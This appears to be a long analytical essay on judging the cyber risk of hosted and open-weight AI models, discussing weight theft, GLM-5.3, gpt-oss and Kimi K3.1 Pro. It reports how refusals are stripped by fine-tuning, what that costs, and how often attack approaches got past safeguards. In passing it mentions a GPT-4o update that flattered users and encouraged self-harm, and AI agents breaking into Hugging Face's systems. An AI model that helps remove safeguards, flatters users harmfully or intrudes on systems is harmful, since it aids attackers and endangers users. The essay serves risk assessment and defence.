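Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the host's screening, logs or bans. They can also easily remove its trained refusals, as AISI found with open-weight models, and the developer can't patch the stolen copy.

Theft of a model's weights would change a verdict more if the verdict relies heavily on the system around the model. The change would be especially large for Fable 5, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5. A thief would get Mythos 5's hacking ability instead of help at about the level of Opus 4.8.

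A theft may give fewer people access to the model at first than publication would, but it could be worse in other ways. When a developer publishes a model, the release is public and defenders can use the model too. A thief can keep the theft secret, so that defenders plan as if the model were still behind safeguards. If the thief later posts the file online, the model becomes openly available, even though the developer may never have tested it for open release.

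An order like the one in June would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy. Anthropic could have taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that evening, but a thief would have kept using them while defenders lost access.

A verdict on a hosted model therefore depends on the assumption, stated or not, that the developer can protect the weights from both outsiders and its own staff in every data centre that runs the model. A company may be able to keep out ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service, in which case its verdict of low risk applies only to the criminals. The developer should state which attackers it expects to keep out, and whether it would know if one had succeeded.

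## What ends when a model's weights are published

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without having to steal them. The developer can still apply safeguards on its own servers, but people can avoid those safeguards by running a downloaded copy. According to AISI, the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access and withdraw the model is "lost permanently" at release, because people can copy the weights, share them and run them on private, unmonitored systems.

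### Which safeguards end

The downloaded file does not contain the host's classifiers, monitoring or bans. A developer can publish its classifiers alongside the weights, and a company building an app for the public might well install them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch such tools off. A criminal has no reason to leave them on. The developer also cannot review the logs of a private copy or close its user's account.

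Published weights still include the model's trained refusals, but users can remove them. Casper and colleagues argue that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

Many people use open models without downloading them, through either the developer's own service or another company that runs the published weights. The protection that remains depends on how an attacker accesses the model.

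| Safeguard | Developer's own service | Another company's service | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain if the company runs the original weights | Remain until the user removes them |
| Classifiers | The developer can run them | The company decides | The user decides |
| Monitoring and logs | The developer can review them | The company may keep logs, but the developer cannot normally see them | Nobody else sees the requests |
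| Identity checks and bans | The developer can apply them | The company decides | None |
| Withdrawal | The developer can close the service | The company can stop offering the model | Nobody can recall the copy |

An attacker can choose any of the three columns, so strict rules on the developer's own service protect the public only from people who don't look elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to illustrate that a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

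Developers permanently lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but the danger it poses can change. It may fall as defenders fix the flaws the model can find and attackers move on to better models, though new tools can make an old model more useful and some organisations take years to install updates. If a developer misjudges the risk of an open model, the mistake matters for as long as attackers find the model worth using.

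### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 and published the weights about two weeks later. Anthropic's security researchers then tested how well the model could attack software and how well its safeguards held. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors.

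The study compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders in April because of its skill at building exploits. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post that relays the study's detailed figures. The difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 other tasks, based on open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

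Anthropic's staff also tried the Z.ai models on more realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a local copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour of their own time on the task. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them in a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working chain of exploits. This took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

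These results concern capability. To test the safeguards, the researchers tried three approaches to getting GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks in a simulated world, making 50 attempts with each. The model complied in 64%, 92% or 100% of attempts, depending on the approach. Fasano and colleagues report that the same approaches did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models.

The comparison between GLM-5.3 and Claude partly reflects how the two models were released. Vonk notes that two of the three attacks are impossible on hosted Claude, because they need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. Claude's resistance to those two therefore isn't evidence of how well Anthropic trained it to refuse. The researchers could try the remaining attack on both models, and GLM-5.3 complied 64% of the time, while Claude refused. Someone estimating harm should still count all three attacks,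 since real attackers have the same extra access to GLM-5.3. But only the 64% figure helps show whether Z.ai did a worse job than Anthropic of training its model.

Anthropic also measured what it costs to remove the model's refusals by altering its weights. Its researchers used about 2,200 hours of computing on data-centre chips, worth roughly $4,400. They estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2% to 12% and answered science questions just as well.

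For comparison, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 at more than $14,000. Both figures leave out much of the human expertise involved, and the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. More importantly, Anthropic can close a jailbreak once it knows about it, but Z.ai cannot put the refusals back into an altered copy of GLM-5.3.

Not every attacker has to pay the $1,200 to remove the model's refusals. According to Vonk, altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. Once a reliable one is available, other attackers only need to find and download it. A verdict that relies on that cost may therefore hold for less than a week.

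### Z.ai's case for publishing

Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters on the day of the announcement that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. A select group of partners would get the model first. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

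Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It also planned a "trusted access" programme that would limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. These measures could make Z.ai's hosted service considerably safer, but only the training is built into the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

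The two-week hold could still have helped. Casper and colleagues include staged release among the ways to manage the risks of open models, because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it gives up control. Partners can also use the time to find and fix flaws, but two weeks is short for that because someone has to write each fix and users have to install it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary measures with the more permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

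Z.ai's main argument for publishing was that a few companies with closed models should not control advanced defensive tools, and that open-source developers and small security teams should have them too. It announced an initiative called Open Source Shield to audit selected open-source projects and provide access to its models for defensive work. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

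Hugging Face had already needed such a model for defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that summer, it used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. Vetted access might have solved this problem, but an organisation under attack may not have time to apply, and some defenders cannot get it at all. Anthropic, for example, blocks access from inside China, so a security team there cannot rely on Claude.

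This is a good argument for giving more defenders access, but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because Z.ai could have offered hosted access to small teams around the world and kept its monitoring. Publication helps defenders most when they cannot send their data to Z.ai, cannot depend on a foreign company, or do work that a host's classifiers would wrongly block. There may be many such defenders, but neither Z.ai nor Anthropic has published an estimate that would let anyone weigh their gain against the attackers'.

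### Were the safeguards "meaningful"?

The original GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, which would stop some people who ask once and give up. Fasano and colleagues' claim that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards" is therefore too strong if taken literally. Vonk also notes that Anthropic doesn't mention the two-week hold.

The phrase is fair as a judgement about serious attackers. Even the least effective of Anthropic's three approaches would succeed more often than not, and an attacker could use an altered copy of the model instead. Z.ai's two weeks of work don't change this, because a safeguard counts in a verdict on an open model only if it survives release.

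The phrase is more misleading when Fasano and colleagues use it to set GLM-5.3 apart from "other frontier models", because weak protection against misuse is common among capable open models. Safeguards largely failed to impede AISI's tests of other recent open models, and CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

Anthropic is also a competitor, since it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them. Vonk observes that Anthropic's concern about the model can be both genuine and commercially convenient. The same applies to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who responded to the launch by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai has a commercial interest too, because its open models have won it users abroad.

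Anthropic's interest is a reason to look closely at its choice of tests and words, but not to dismiss its measurements. Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, Z.ai or any independent group with enough computing power can repeat the tests, including the removal of the model's refusals, and could show if the 64% or the $4,400 were badly wrong. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claims about its own models nearly as thoroughly.

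### What still limits misuse

Even without safeguards, GLM-5.3 is hard to run at home. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would need about 753 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has. The card's Hugging Face page also lists 37 quantisations, versions that store the parameters less precisely to save space. At half a byte per parameter, the model would still need about 377 gigabytes.

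But attackers can rent the hardware. If a private copy needs eight data-centre chips at $2 an hour each, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, a full day would cost $384. That might deter a casual attacker, but a criminal group that expects to extort thousands of dollars from each victim could easily afford it. The hardware does limit scale, because running hundreds of attacks at once would require many more chips.

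Skill may be a greater obstacle. Someone has to set up the rented machines, give the model suitable tools and recognise when it has gone wrong. The researcher who spent less than an hour on the browser was a professional who knew what to ask for, so a beginner might need much longer or fail. An exploit is also only part of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Firefox exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. The exploit could copy files from a user's computer, but only if the user visited a website the attacker had prepared. The attacker would still have to attract victims to the site, find something valuable among their files, and avoid getting caught.

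However, agents can take over more of this work as they improve, and people can package what they have learned into tools for others. Assessors therefore need to remeasure from time to time how much skill limits misuse. A verdict that relied on that limit in August might be out of date by the following spring, and nobody could then withdraw the model.

The remaining limits are the policies of companies that distribute or run open models. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 can screen requests, keep logs, ban customers and decline to offer altered versions. The $20.40 price of the GLM-5.3-Flash session applies to Z.ai's own service, where Z.ai could in principle notice the attack. An attacker who wants privacy has to pay for hardware or find a less careful host.

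A website that distributes models can also take down copies altered to remove refusals. Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible, although it does nothing about copies people already have. Despite such policies, there are still thousands of open text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Licences may not help much either. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute it.

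These companies could probably reduce casual misuse by acting together, since a curious person may give up if an altered model isn't on the first few sites they check, but a determined attacker needs only one site or one acquaintance with a copy. Companies that rent out computers offer even less protection, because they may know who is paying but don't usually inspect what their customers run.

### What happened after the release

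If the practical limits were weak, attacks might have risen after Z.ai published the weights. In early October, more than a month later, Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Later that month, a wave of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed, which people called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. By 30 October, Lambert still largely held his view but said he was nervous about it. He was also unsure that "fine" was the right word for the costly changes the software industry would have to make, though he thought it suited people who, like him, had already expected a difficult period.

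Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures is strong evidence about GLM-5.3. A disclosed flaw is often one that defenders have found and are fixing, so a surge of disclosures may partly reflect AI models helping defenders. Attacks can also take months to plan or discover. Investigators who suspect that an attacker used AI may be unable to tell which model, because a private copy leaves no logs with a host. The developer of a hosted model can search its records for signs of misuse, but publishing a model's weights both increases the risk and removes much of the evidence needed to measure it.

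The page for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in a month. This figure is hard to interpret because some people and automated systems download a model repeatedly, and the great majority of users probably have no interest in crime. But with so many downloads, nobody could track down every copy.

### What open weights are good for

Publishing weights also lets an organisation run a model on its own machines without sending any data to the provider, a benefit that a hosted service cannot fully match. A security team's data may include stolen passwords, details of unfixed flaws or customers' records, which the team might be unwilling or legally unable to share. The same privacy also prevents the provider from seeing how an attacker uses the model.

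Open models are also more dependable in that a provider cannot change or withdraw a defender's copy. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, its customers lost access within hours. Nobody could have cut off a hospital running its own copy of GLM-5.2 that way.

The savings can be large. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost an average of $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In a similar comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Cheap models also help attackers, but without them a small charity or open-source project may be unable to scan all its code.

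Independent researchers benefit as well. Some safety research requires access to the weights, including some work by AISI's Model Transparency team. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release let outsiders do safety research on a system close to the frontier. This research can also improve the safeguards on closed models.

Anyone deciding whether to publish a model should take these benefits into account, but they support a verdict of low risk only where they reduce the number or severity of attacks, for example by helping defenders fix flaws. A developer might reasonably decide that cheaper medical software and better research justify some additional danger. It should then say that the benefits outweigh the risk, so that readers can dispute that judgment and don't mistake it for a finding that the model is harmless.

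### Whether an open model can be low risk

An open model can be judged a low cyber risk if it cannot give attackers much help even after they remove its safeguards, as OpenAI argued about gpt-oss-120b.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never reached ExploitBench's highest stage in testing, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This is evidence that Kimi K3 could not build complete exploits for hardened software at the time. It doesn't show that the model was useless for easier attacks, and fine-tuning might have improved its results.

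The article took the Kimi K3 result as a sign that people might be more alarmed about open models than the threat warrants. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, published a few weeks later, show why an inability verdict on one open model should not be extended to others.

A developer can try in advance to make a model unable to help attackers. One method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less knowledge for anyone to recover later. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has significantly reduced what models know about some biological dangers, and that the effect is more durable when developers remove a whole technical field than when they target attitudes such as a readiness to refuse. However, one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective.

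Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that has never learned how exploits work would be of limited use for confirming and fixing flaws. Researchers also don't know how reliably training a model on harmless material keeps it from gaining dangerous skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the company says in its model card that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected", and the gains were largest in exploitation.

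A developer could instead try to base a low-risk verdict on practical limits, for instance by arguing that lone criminals cannot afford to run a very large model. That might be true on the day of release, but it would depend on rental prices, compressed versions and other companies' policies, none of which the developer controls. It also would not cover organised groups. Refusals are no better a basis, given how quickly altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared.

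That leaves lack of capability as the only property of the model itself that can durably support a low risk verdict. (A developer may also argue that attackers already have something just as good, but that is a claim about marginal risk.) The release cannot be undone, and other people can train the weights further, so a finding about what the weights cannot do has to allow for what they may later be trained to do. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training.

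## How fine-tuning changes what a model can do

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and it can add skill. If testers found that a model could not do a task even without refusals interfering, only added skill could make that finding wrong. A model that cannot build a working exploit at release may later learn to do so through fine-tuning.

In one example from *Bait* (2026), a paper on defending models against harmful training, OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused a request for help with a cyberattack. After harmful training it no longer refused, but nothing in the example suggests it learned anything new about hacking.

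Adding skill to a model is harder than removing its refusals. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about $1,200 of computing. Making a model better at hacking takes suitable practice tasks and often much more computing power, and no one can know in advance how much the model will improve.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. Developers of other recent open models had estimated the danger from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues objected that a determined attacker would change the model before using it.

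OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. It then took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It first trained a version of the model to stop refusing requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

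For hacking, the researchers also trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, mostly at high-school and university level. The model could use security tools and browse the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They reserved professional-level challenges and five simulated networks (four easy, one medium) for the final test.

They compared the results with those of one model, OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High in cybersecurity. They had no human scores, but they expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

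The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both versions scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless the researchers gave them hints. A test on which every model scores zero can show that they all lack an important skill, but not whether training brought one closer to having it.

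Wallace and colleagues give several reasons for the small gain. The original model had never refused a task in these cyber tests, so removing its refusals made no difference. Web access helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses in managing time, using tools and persisting with promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers were not surprised that a little more practice on hacking tasks did not fix these problems.

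They also tried other ways to improve the model's scores, but none raised them by more than four percentage points. An attacker could let the model retry each challenge, but the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That might be practical for a rich attacker searching open-source code in private, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably alert the defenders.

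The study contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI also argued that gpt-oss added little to the open models people already had. The study is good evidence that this model, with this amount of additional training, was far from being able to carry out an attack by itself.

### What the study could not exclude

A better-funded attacker might have achieved more. The researchers describe their training data as relatively small, and it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were also basic. They cite earlier work in which agents did better when they could delegate tasks to other agents, and accept that specialised security software might also have helped.

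Later tools are harder to allow for, because a test in 2025 could not include methods that nobody had invented yet, whatever its budget. OpenAI could have reduced the problem by repeating the test every few months with the latest methods. But it could not have recalled the weights if a later test had gone badly, so the original result needed a large safety margin. The zero scores on the simulated networks suggest that there was a margin, but not how large it was.

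Comparing models with o3 also limits what the study can show. A model can score below o3 and still help a criminal attack poorly defended targets, since OpenAI's High threshold concerns reasonably hardened targets and attacks at scale. Some of the cyber scores had margins of error several percentage points wide.

Other developers could use the same method, but they do not always report doing so. In its model card for GLM-5.3, Z.ai reports no test of whether further training could make the finished model better at hacking. Such a test would have been especially relevant because Z.ai had just shown how large an effect further training could have.

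### GLM-5.3 and its unchanged base

Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text and code, then use post-training to turn it into a useful assistant or agent. Fine-tuning by a user is a similar process, but the developer usually has far more computing power and better data.

Because GLM-5.3 kept GLM-5.2's base model, post-training accounts for all the gains that Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*:

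| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in open-source software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in V8 into exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | Exploit flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel | 29 of 869 tasks | 105 of 869 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | The same, with more time | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |
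| DeepSWE | Complete general programming tasks | 46.2% | 66.9% |

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model improved much more at exploitation than at triggering known flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the gains went beyond what Z.ai had intended. A company can therefore give a model a dangerous skill while training it for a related one that is easier to justify.

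Z.ai ran these tests itself, and the scores need careful interpretation. On ExploitBench, it counted a stage if the model reached it in any of three rounds. The technology company noze, in an article also titled *GLM-5.3*, points out that models often score on ExploitBench by using a different flaw from the one in the task. The share of flags that came from the intended flaw ranged from only 36% to 83%, depending on the model. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, though an attacker would usually be satisfied with either.

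According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 also did better than GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's tests, which suggests that the improvement was not just due to how Z.ai ran its own tests.

Post-training helped GLM-5.3 a lot, whereas hacking practice had barely helped gpt-oss. One likely reason is that Z.ai trained its model on a much wider range of work. Problems such as giving up early and using tools badly held gpt-oss back, and general training on long programming tasks might fix them. GLM-5.3 improved greatly at programming as well as at hacking. If this explanation is right, a test that uses only hacking challenges can miss the kind of training that would help an attacker most.

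But there are other possible explanations. GLM-5.3 is a much larger model than gpt-oss-120b, and its base model may have held more knowledge that training could bring out. Training methods also improved in the year between the two releases. Comparing two models that differ in so many ways can't separate these causes. To test whether the breadth of training matters, a developer could train copies of the same open model, some narrowly and some broadly, and measure how much each copy improved at hacking.

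### What a verdict on a published base can cover

On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a much stronger model with the same base. CAISI's finding was still correct for the GLM-5.2 file that people had downloaded, but it did not establish a limit on what the base could do. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 separately in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

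Z.ai's success may be weak evidence of what an attacker could do, because Z.ai has experienced staff, large amounts of training data and perhaps unpublished earlier versions of the model. A criminal group that downloaded GLM-5.2 would have had none of these, and OpenAI's experiment suggests that even spending a few million dollars might not have made the model much more capable.

This objection is strong if the verdict covers only what criminals can do themselves. However, another AI company, a university or a government could improve the model for a legitimate reason and publish the result, as Z.ai did, which anyone, including criminals, could then download. A verdict on open weights should therefore consider the most capable organisation that might train the model further and share it, as well as the typical attacker.

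No developer can test for unlimited further training, because an organisation with enough money could train a model until it was effectively a new one. For a verdict to be useful, the developer would need to state how much further training it covers. For example, the developer might report that the model stayed far below a threshold after a million dollars' worth of training on programming and security tasks. Readers could then judge how likely it was that someone would spend ten times as much.

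The developer also has evidence from its own training. If a model's hacking scores were still rising when training stopped, more training would probably raise them further. If the scores had levelled off long before, the developer would have better grounds for an inability argument, although a new kind of practice task could still make them rise again. Developers could publish how the scores changed during training without revealing how they trained the model.

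How long a verdict holds also depends on how far the model is from the threshold. A modest amount of fine-tuning could overturn a verdict that a model falls just short of being able to attack companies, but a verdict on a model that fails at nearly every step of an attack should last longer. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 was clearly behind those models but could already complete much of the attack.

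### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. On the Kimi blog, Moonshot describes it as a version of K3 that received substantially more computing during post-training. This time, the company tried to limit the increase in hacking skill before it published the weights.

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training continued. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it kept the material that taught general coding skills.

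The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to use the flaw to run code of its choosing. A comparison version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the version for release solved 81%. The older K3 solved 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

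The apparent effect of removing the security material depends on how it is measured. Post-training with the material would have raised the score by 57.5 percentage points over K3, and leaving it out reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. But scores near 100% are hard to raise, so percentage points can understate a change there. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Measured by the logarithm of the odds of success, as in CAISI's scale, the removal eliminated a little over a quarter of the gain.

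By any count, the released model is far better at building exploits than K3. It solves 81% of such tasks, so it cannot be judged incapable of them. Moonshot argued that the model would not extend the frontier of cyber capability, which is a comparison with other companies' models, and did not claim that the model was unable to build exploits.

Moonshot still deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because developers rarely show what a model could have done without a safety measure. Maier calls the account frank but notes that the benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't check it. He also writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. The company may not have intended to teach hacking, but the training did include security tasks.

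The effect may have been small for several reasons. Programming and exploitation require many of the same skills, and Moonshot kept the programming tasks. The removal also affected only the training after K3, so it could not by itself erase what K3 had already learned. And the filter may have missed relevant material, since a discussion of an ordinary software bug can teach a model something about exploiting it.

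OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. It cut several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's original training data by about half. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general abilities whose data was not cut this way. Halving a source is much weaker than removing it, so this result doesn't show that filtering always fails. Casper and colleagues say filtering efforts are hard to compare because model cards often omit basic facts, such as how much data the developer removed.

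### Can someone train the skill back?

Anyone can try to undo Moonshot's change, because the weights are public on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. Plenty of security material is public too, and Moonshot has shown that training with such material can take a model built on K3 to 90.5% on Moonshot's test. Others might not match that result without Moonshot's data and computing power, but the released model is already most of the way to that score.

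Moonshot could have measured how long the reduction would last by giving the finished model additional security training, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Maier's account of the announcement mentions no such test. Without one, the 81% measures only what the model can do as released.

Research on tamper resistance aims to make harmful fine-tuning fail. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 recent defences and divided them into two groups. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make the training ruin its general abilities, so that the model complies with harmful requests but is useless to the attacker.

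Zloczower and colleagues tested six of these defences on four small open-weight models. They kept the harmful training the same but continued it for longer, checking the models along the way. They tried three settings for each combination of model and defence, making 72 runs. In every run, the model gave more harmful answers at the end than at release. In the most aggressive setting, the defended versions of one model, Llama-3.1, ended up almost as harmful as the undefended version.

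The attacker has the advantage of moving second. A developer has to choose a defence before releasing the weights, and an attacker can then study the released model and decide how long to train it. Even if a developer honestly reports that a defence survived a certain amount of training, an attacker can train for longer.

One defence did keep harmful answers rare on one of the models throughout the test. In some other runs, the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. That loss could matter a good deal for hacking, because a model that can no longer plan or write working code is little help in a long attack. But an attacker who has the original file can start again with different training, and needs to succeed only once.

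This study, however, mostly concerns whether models would give harmful answers again after their makers had trained them to be safe. The researchers did not remove hacking knowledge and then try to restore it. Their models also had 7 or 8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on trained refusals in an open model, but only indirect evidence about whether someone could restore the skill that Moonshot removed.

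Teaching a model a skill it never acquired is probably harder for an attacker than removing a refusal. Casper and colleagues say that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first phase of training and that removing it afterwards is difficult. This favours filtering training data from the start over Moonshot's later intervention. Filtering mistakes are expensive, though, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed too much.

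Even removing all hacking data might not be enough, because a model may develop hacking ability from related skills. Practice at finding flaws apparently also made GLM-5.3 better at exploiting them. A developer that removes hacking data should treat the drop in hacking ability as temporary until someone has tried hard to reverse it and failed.

### Fine-tuning through a host

When customers fine-tune a model on a company's servers, without getting the weights, the risk usually falls between that of an ordinary hosted model and that of open weights. Customers can change what the model does, but the host can see how they are changing it.

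Other companies also sell this service for open-weight models, including Applied Compute, which offers full fine-tuning of Kimi K3. In the company's own trial, K3 took less than a day to reach a level on a long coding task that a much smaller model had needed several days to reach. Few customers could afford to set up the hardware to train such a large model themselves, so the service makes fine-tuning easier. The provider could also notice a suspicious training job, which it could not do if the customer trained the model privately.

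The host can first screen the training data, which should catch obvious material such as a collection of ransomware. But a security company that wants a better tool for confirming flaws may upload the same tasks as a criminal. A customer with harmless data might also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Zloczower and colleagues cite research showing that even ordinary fine-tuning can have this effect. Casper and colleagues note that several researchers have used fine-tuning services to get around a model's safeguards.

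A host can also intervene during training, which a developer of open weights cannot do. Some of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues reviewed came from research on fine-tuning services. One includes a step that adjusts how much the model learns from each of the customer's examples, which works only if the host controls the training. Such a defence need not withstand unlimited training, because the host decides when it stops.

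The most important check comes after fine-tuning, when the host can test the finished model. If its hacking scores have risen sharply, the host can refuse to run it, limit who can use it or monitor it more closely. The test should measure both refusals and skill, because a model that still refuses every openly criminal request may have become much better at exploitation. A jailbreak would then help an attacker more.

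Testing every version thoroughly would be expensive. AISI reported a cost of about $85 per run on The Last Ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, ten runs on each of 1,000 customised models would cost about $850,000. A host could save money by giving every version a short test and running the full set only when a score rises or the training data look suspicious. The short test would miss some dangerous versions, so the host should also keep monitoring how customers use the models.

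A published verdict on the original model does not cover any of these versions. Evaluators might find that the original cannot build exploits for hardened software, while a customer uses a version that can. A host that offers fine-tuning could instead promise to test each version and withhold any that scores above a stated limit. This turns an inability argument into a control argument, because the argument holds only while the host keeps testing and enforces the limit. The customised weights must also stay on the host's servers, because each customer download would in effect be a small open-weight release.

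## Low risk compared with the models attackers already have

A developer may be able to argue that a release is low risk, even if the model is good at hacking and anyone can download it, on the grounds that its marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what attackers could do without it.

A verdict based on marginal risk also depends on its date. An open model that can build exploits adds more risk when no other open model can than it would a year later if several could. A developer has some control over its own safeguards and weights, but none over what its competitors publish or when.

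### What a new model adds

In the invented example of 1,000 attempted attacks a year, 100 succeeded with the capable model when its weights were open and 2.5 when it was hosted. Both figures include attacks that would have succeeded without the model.

Suppose attackers can already download an older open model that gives each attempt an 8% chance of success, so 1,000 attempts produce 80 successes. If the developer publishes the new model, which raises the chance to 10%, and every attacker switches to it, 1,000 attempts produce 100 successes, 20 more than without the release.

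If the developer hosts the model instead, safeguards block its full help in all but 25 attempts. Those 25 attempts produce an average of 2.5 successes, compared with 2 if the attackers had used the older model. In the other 975 attempts, attackers use the older model and succeed 78 times. The total is 80.5 successes, 0.5 more than without the hosted release.

Both results follow from one formula:

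added successes = attempts that get full help × (new success rate − existing success rate)

An attacker who switches models gains only the difference between the two models' success rates. As the existing model improves, that difference shrinks, and so do both additions.

| Success rate with the existing open model | Successes without the release | Added by open weights | Added by hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
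| 0% | 0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 4% | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 8% | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 9% | 90 | 10 | 0.25 |
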